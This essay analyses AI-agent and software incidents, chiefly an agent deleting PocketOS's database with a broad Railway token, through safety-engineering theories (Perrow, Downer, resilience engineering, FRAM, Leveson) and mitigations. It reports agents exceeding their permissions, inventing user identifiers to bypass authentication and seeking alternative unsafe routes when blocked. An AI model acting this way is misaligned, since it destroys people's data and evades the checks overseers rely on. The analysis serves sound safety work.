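This is a strong reply to the objection that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do, because it covers an agent that searches unrelated files, one that follows an old note, and a thief who steals the credential. Crane came to a similar view after the deletion, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits should be built into the API and the tokens.

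The requirement still depends on knowing what each credential allows. Before the deletion, Crane would have believed that PocketOS already met it. To check, somebody has to find every credential the agent can reach, then either test each one's permissions or get reliable information about them from the supplier. This is easier than predicting an agent's behaviour because the number of credentials is limited, but it has to be repeated as people create new ones.

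PocketOS also depended on the limits that Railway offered, which may not have included a token restricted to managing domains. Abdelwahab describes a Railway feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a team. At the time, it did not cover deletion and could restrict only two actions, both of which make a service reachable from the public internet.

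Restricting that one token might not have been enough, because the agent might have looked for another token when Railway refused its request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control agents, describes similar behaviour in tests. Agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when software blocked the first one. The software stopped up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

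The requirement therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach. The simplest way to meet it is to run the agent on a separate machine that holds only the credentials it needs. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and does not leave them on the user's disk. Users choose which projects the agent can access, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. An agent may still misuse a permitted tool or find an older token that nobody has removed, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

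Some agents also need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. An agent that maintains a live database may have to delete old records, and the calendar agent has to send emails. The analyst cannot remove these permissions, so they have to work out when using them would be unsafe.

Railway could protect the data without knowing anything about PocketOS's credentials, and it now does so by delaying API deletions for 48 hours. Crane wrote that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so the delay would have given him ample time to cancel the deletion. It would be less useful if nobody noticed the mistake, as with Google's bad quota cut. Being able to undo an action also does not help when the harm is immediate. In the calendar agent's case, the user cannot take the information back once Bob has read it.

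## Are some couplings impossible to anticipate, and what limits the damage?

Railway's 48-hour delay protects a database even if nobody has predicted what might delete it. How much an organisation should rely on protections like this rather than on analysis depends partly on how many dangerous couplings careful people can find in advance. Sociologists and engineers have argued about this since Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

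### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, but in a complex system, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way no designer anticipated and defeat these safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the system cannot avoid the risk of it, even though it may be rare. He thinks accidents that begin with an ordinary broken part are far more frequent and preventable.

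Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. A system with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion different sets of four parts. Nearly all of these sets are harmless, but nobody could examine every one to find the exceptions. If a system has a billion independent opportunities for an accident, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%.

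Perrow also argues that safeguards can create new accidents. Adding one safety device to the 1,000 parts creates another 166 million possible sets of four parts. One of the failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar case at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

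Perrow's remedy for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once is to abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

### Downer's reasonable mistakes

The sociologist John Downer describes accidents that can arise from a single false belief. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

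Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why the engineers thought this could not happen. They divided the aircraft's skin into 10-inch panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that a crack would open one panel and release the pressure safely. They tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, the equivalent of twice its intended life, and found no major cracks.

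The test fuselage was new and properly bonded, and it was tested in a dry laboratory. Flight 243's aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air. Salt water had seeped into gaps between its badly bonded metal sheets, and many small cracks joined into a tear far longer than the design allowed for.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technological belief that people had good reason to hold but that proves false. Every test leaves out most of the world, and engineers decide what to leave out using beliefs that may be wrong. Downer (2019) adds in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that the number of factors that might matter is potentially infinite, and testers can control only some of them.

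A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice because it needs the same rare combination of failures, but an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the mistaken belief behind it. In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner, which crashed into the sea. Investigators could not determine the cause, and within four months metal fatigue destroyed a second Comet. Downer attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to decades of investigating crashes while keeping new designs similar enough to old ones that the lessons still apply. He expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems. This is worrying for AI agents, whose models and tools may change before anybody has learned much from the last version.

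The Aloha accident is an imperfect example because the industry already knew that some early 737s had bonding faults that caused cracks, and investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. The engineers wrongly believed that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Downer also presents the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science when it was built. But he concedes that the science may have advanced before the accident, which weakens the case. Even if a belief was reasonable when engineers designed a system, relying on it twenty years later can be negligent if nobody has checked it since.

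### Preparing for surprise

Resilience engineers assume that surprises will happen and study how people and systems cope with them. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. Its opposite is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when a surprise tests those limits. Waymo's remote assistance coped with ordinary days and smaller outages but was brittle during the San Francisco blackout, when requests surged and it fell behind.

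Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, describes the Cloudflare outage as a case of saturation, in which a system reaches one of its limits. Every complex system has many limits, and engineers discover some of them only by exceeding them. He prefers limits that programmers set deliberately, such as Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, because they tend to produce clearer error messages. The software that failed was there to protect customers from bots. Hochstein thinks protective software does more good than harm, but that in very reliable systems it often causes the surprises.

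Hochstein's other example is the AWS outage of October 2025. Amazon restored the missing directory entries for DynamoDB by 2:25 a.m. but needed more than twelve additional hours to restore every service. An automatic health check caused part of the trouble by repeatedly taking healthy machines out of service. Engineers turned off these removals by hand, which ended the connection errors. They had no written procedure for another part of the recovery and had to improvise. Hochstein concludes that companies should invest in spare capacity, manual controls and staff who know when to use them, as well as in preventing the failures they can predict.

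### FRAM and ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how everyday work succeeds and sometimes fails. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, things go right and wrong in basically the same way. Conditions never completely match the instructions, so people adjust. The adjustments usually work, but occasionally several ordinary variations coincide and reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

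An analyst using FRAM first lists the functions a system performs and describes each by up to six aspects, as *Introduction to FRAM* explains. For the grocery chain, one function is "review the bread forecast":

| Aspect | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function works on or responds to | The forecast file |
| Output | What it produces | An order for the bakery |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Staff have counted yesterday's leftovers |
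| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Fifteen minutes of the manager's time |
| Control | What guides it | Rules for changing a forecast |
| Time | When it must happen | The bakery's deadline |

Functions connect where the output of one is an aspect of another. The analyst considers how each function normally varies, traces how those variations could combine, and recommends ways to reduce the unwanted ones.

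Suppose some of Friday's sales reach the pipeline late, so Saturday's forecast is too low. This has caused no trouble before because managers noticed and raised the order. But this Saturday a deputy is in charge and, with customers waiting, approves the forecast without reading it. That is usually harmless too, since most forecasts are right. Together, the two variations leave the shop short of bread, although nothing has broken and nobody has done anything unusual.

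The *FRAM Handbook* (2018) assumes nothing in advance about how a system is organised or what might cause trouble, so an analyst can include connections that a diagram of controllers and commands would omit. Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability* notes that Hollnagel recommends interviews and field observations to learn how people normally work. An analyst who asked the staffing team how it schedules cashiers would soon hear about the forecast file, but would first have to think of interviewing that team.

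### Leveson's replies

Leveson, Dulac and Marais agree with Perrow that redundancy, such as backup systems, adds complexity and can cause accidents. They object that it is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or shape connectors so that the wrong two don't fit. These changes need not add complexity, and some reduce it. Engineers can also limit the harm from accidents they haven't predicted, as when a shipbuilder provides lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

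The two sides agree on several points. Dulac and colleagues accept that it is usually impossible to predict every accident in a complex system, and Perrow, like them, recommends simpler, more loosely coupled designs. Both cite air traffic control, where separate routes and minimum distances between aircraft reduce the coupling. They disagree mainly about how far engineers can loosen a dangerous system while keeping it useful. Looser coupling often makes a system slower to respond. If Cloudflare updated its feature file less often, for example, more attackers would get through.

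In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) accuses Hollnagel of attacking a straw man. In 40 years, she writes, she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. She also thinks he expects too much of operators, who have little chance of understanding a system during an emergency if its designers can't understand it. Operators can adapt only if the designers have given them suitable information and controls.

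The AWS recovery supports both Leveson and Hochstein. The engineers adapted to a surprise, but they could turn off the automatic removals only because the system allowed it. In San Francisco, the dispatchers' main way of reaching Waymo was a hotline that kept them on hold, and they could not have shortened the wait however skilled they were.

Leveson's reply is less convincing for AI models. She writes that engineers must be able to understand designed systems such as cars and aeroplanes, because otherwise they couldn't build and operate them. But developers build and operate language models without being able to explain many of the models' individual decisions.

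She also argues that FRAM only describes a system, much like diagrams engineers have used since the 1960s, and that she knows of no method for analysing that description. Carlucci and colleagues have since used FRAM to identify ways an AI company's safeguards could weaken, but they did not check them against a real company. Her other objection is that FRAM's diagrams show only the connections the analyst knows about. This is fair, but it applies equally to STPA's control structures.

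There is little evidence for resilience engineering in software. Hochstein writes in Surfing Complexity that he knows of no technology company whose reliability team studies ordinary successful work, as Hollnagel recommends. A manual control helped in the AWS case, but one case doesn't show that companies that prepare for surprises have fewer or shorter outages.

### Who already knew?

A coupling can surprise a company even if somebody else knows about it. According to Downer, the sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters in the 1970s and found that people had always overlooked warnings, so more diligence could, at least in principle, have prevented those disasters. Downer's argument is strongest for couplings that nobody knew about.

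In most of the AI incidents with a known mechanism, somebody knew about the coupling or an important part of it. Railway knew what its tokens could do, and another customer had lost a volume the same way 11 days before PocketOS did. A team at OpenAI had seen activity on the agents' message board in May. Hospital staff knew they had changed their diagnosis codes.

In the Cloudflare and Waymo failures, different people knew different parts of the problem. Cloudflare's database engineers knew they were changing permissions, and the builders of its bot software had set the limit of 200 features, but apparently nobody put the two facts together. Waymo knew the sizes of its fleet and remote team, and the city knew that its power sometimes failed.

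The compiler bug at Anthropic, which was present before it did any visible harm, is the best candidate for a coupling nobody knew about. The honking in Waymo's parking lot is another, although somebody who knew both the safety feature and the layout of the lot might have predicted it.

Investigators can publish only the connections they can identify, so the best-documented cases favour connections that people can understand. This pattern therefore doesn't show that unknowable couplings are rare. Hindsight also makes scattered facts look easier to combine than they were. Even so, the incidents show that more diligence could have caught a great deal.

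That diligence can take a lot of time. Suppose an engineer wants to change a database that any of 200 teams might be using. At ten minutes per team, asking them all would take about 33 hours, and the engineer may make several such changes a week. Engineers therefore also need measures that work without a complete list of connections.

### Checks on incoming data

An automatic check can compare new data with earlier data before a model uses it, using measures such as the number of rows, the share of missing values, or how often each code appears. If the bread pipeline held back any figure that had changed by more than half overnight, it would catch the bags of rolls even if nobody had thought of them.

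A rule to reject any feature file with at least 20% more rows than the last would have stopped Cloudflare's bad file, even if the file had only doubled and stayed within the software's limit. Such checks would have helped much less with Google Flu Trends. People search for flu more often every winter, so Google could not tell from the number of searches alone how much of the rise came from its new suggestions. It needed to compare its estimates with the CDC's reports of doctor visits.

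The main drawback of checking every feature is false alarms. Suppose a model has 60 features and the check on each wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, staff will see at least one false alarm on about 45% of days (1 − 0.99^60), and they may start to ignore the alarms. Loosening the checks reduces false alarms, but more real changes will go undetected.

A check can also do harm by acting on its own mistake, as the AWS health check did. Amazon's response, quoted by Surfing Complexity, is to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A data check needs a similar limit. It might keep yesterday's data in use for a day, then require a person to decide what to do.

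### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, engineers give a change to a small share of machines or users, check for problems, and then extend it to the rest. They also keep the old version so they can go back to it, which they call rolling back. Neither method requires them to know in advance what might go wrong.

xAI's update to Grok in July 2025 was live for 16 hours. If xAI's explanation is right, a trial on 1% of replies could have exposed the offensive posts while there were far fewer of them, provided somebody was reading the replies. A staged release would have done nothing for Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, because the trouble began with a fire and not with new software.

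A gradual release also requires someone to monitor the systems where errors could appear. Cloudflare's database engineers released their permission change gradually, but the errors appeared in a different team's product, and the gradual release only made them harder to diagnose. The feature file, however, went to every machine at once.

Small declines in quality take longer to detect than crashes, which would be obvious after a handful of requests. Suppose an update to a chatbot lowers its share of good answers from 90% to 87%. A company would need to score about 1,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level.

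Delay is another drawback. If Cloudflare took an hour to release each feature file, the last machines would be 12 versions behind the newest one. Rollback works much better for files than for models that have already learned from bad data. Unity, for example, had to rebuild its data and retrain its models.

### Failure drills

Engineers can deliberately cause small failures to find out what depends on the part that fails, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down virtual machines at unexpected moments. Surfing Complexity's *The danger of hidden functional roles* (2021) explains that the tool gives engineers a reason to build services that survive the loss of a machine.

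A drill in recovering the database without the original volume would have shown PocketOS's staff that the newest backup they could restore was three months old, even if nobody had imagined an agent deleting the data. Switching off servers would probably not have revealed Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025, because the servers that received the wrong requests were running and still returned answers.

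Drills can create hidden connections of their own. Hochstein imagines a service that develops faults if its machines run too long. Chaos Monkey keeps shutting the machines down before the faults appear, so nobody notices the problem. Then the company pauses all releases and switches off Chaos Monkey to reduce risk, and the service starts to fail.

A drill can also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. Waymo can't cut a city's power to test its cars, so it would have to simulate the requests. A simulation tests only the effects somebody has included, so it might leave out the traffic jams caused by the waiting cars.

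### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is a simpler way of operating when the normal one fails. Cloudflare's proxy, for instance, now falls back on its old configuration, or lets traffic through if it has no old configuration. Letting traffic through suits a news site, which loses more by turning away readers than by admitting a few bots, but a bank might prefer to block it.

For a car, the obvious fallback is to stop, but the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan showed how badly this can work for a whole fleet. A better fallback would move the car out of the way or limit how long it waits. In the invented blackout with 800 cars, the queue for remote advice levelled off at 550. Suppose a car that has waited two minutes treats the dark signal as a four-way stop and proceeds when it judges the way clear. The largest steady number waiting, W, then satisfies

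W = 2 × 0.04 × (800 − W),

which gives about 59 cars. A rule like this could have greatly reduced the jams in San Francisco. Its cost is that some cars would cross without human confirmation.

A fallback also needs something to trigger it. Unity's advertising models kept making predictions after training on bad data, so a rule for what to do when a model stops working would not have helped.

Fallbacks add software that engineers rarely use, which supports Perrow's warning about safeguards. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

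### Credentials and reversible actions

Restricting a credential's permissions limits what an agent or thief can do with it, and setting an expiry limits how long it works. Suppose a company creates 200 tokens a year for short jobs and never deletes them. After two years, an agent searching the company's files could find 400 working tokens. If each token expired after 24 hours, there would usually be only one working token or none.

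A narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a short-lived one would probably have expired before the agent found it. Railway's new delay would have made the deletion reversible. But narrow credentials would not have stopped the OpenAI agents from sharing a message board, because the agents communicated through a package store they were supposed to use.

These limits are inconvenient. A token may expire halfway through a long job, and somebody has to approve each new permission. Staff who are tired of interruptions may grant broader access than a task needs. Carlucci and colleagues found no public account of who writes the access policies that AI companies' controls enforce, so it is unclear who would notice if access kept widening. Delayed deletion also means that a company must keep data for two more days even when a customer wants it gone immediately.

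### Watching the assumptions

In her 2026 paper on loss prevention, Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change, planned or unplanned, in the assumptions a system's safety depends on. She proposes using the assumptions engineers record during hazard analysis as leading indicators, or early signs that risk is rising. Process plants commonly count leaks for this purpose, but she writes that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

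For each assumption, engineers can choose something to measure, set a limit, and make one person responsible for acting when the measurement passes that limit. They have to name the assumption, but they don't have to predict what will make it false. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, assumed that the remote team could answer requests promptly. Every month, the company could have calculated how long an answer would take if every car in the city asked for help within the same hour. That time would have increased as the fleet grew, long before a substation caught fire.

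Leveson presents this as a proposal, and her examples don't test whether companies that use it have fewer accidents. Using it mostly takes staff time. Checking fifty assumptions, at an hour each per month, would take about 600 hours a year. That may be reasonable for a robotaxi company, but it is a lot for a firm the size of PocketOS.

The method also can't cover assumptions that nobody writes down. Before the honking began, Waymo's engineers would have had little reason to list the assumption that a reversing vehicle has a human driver.
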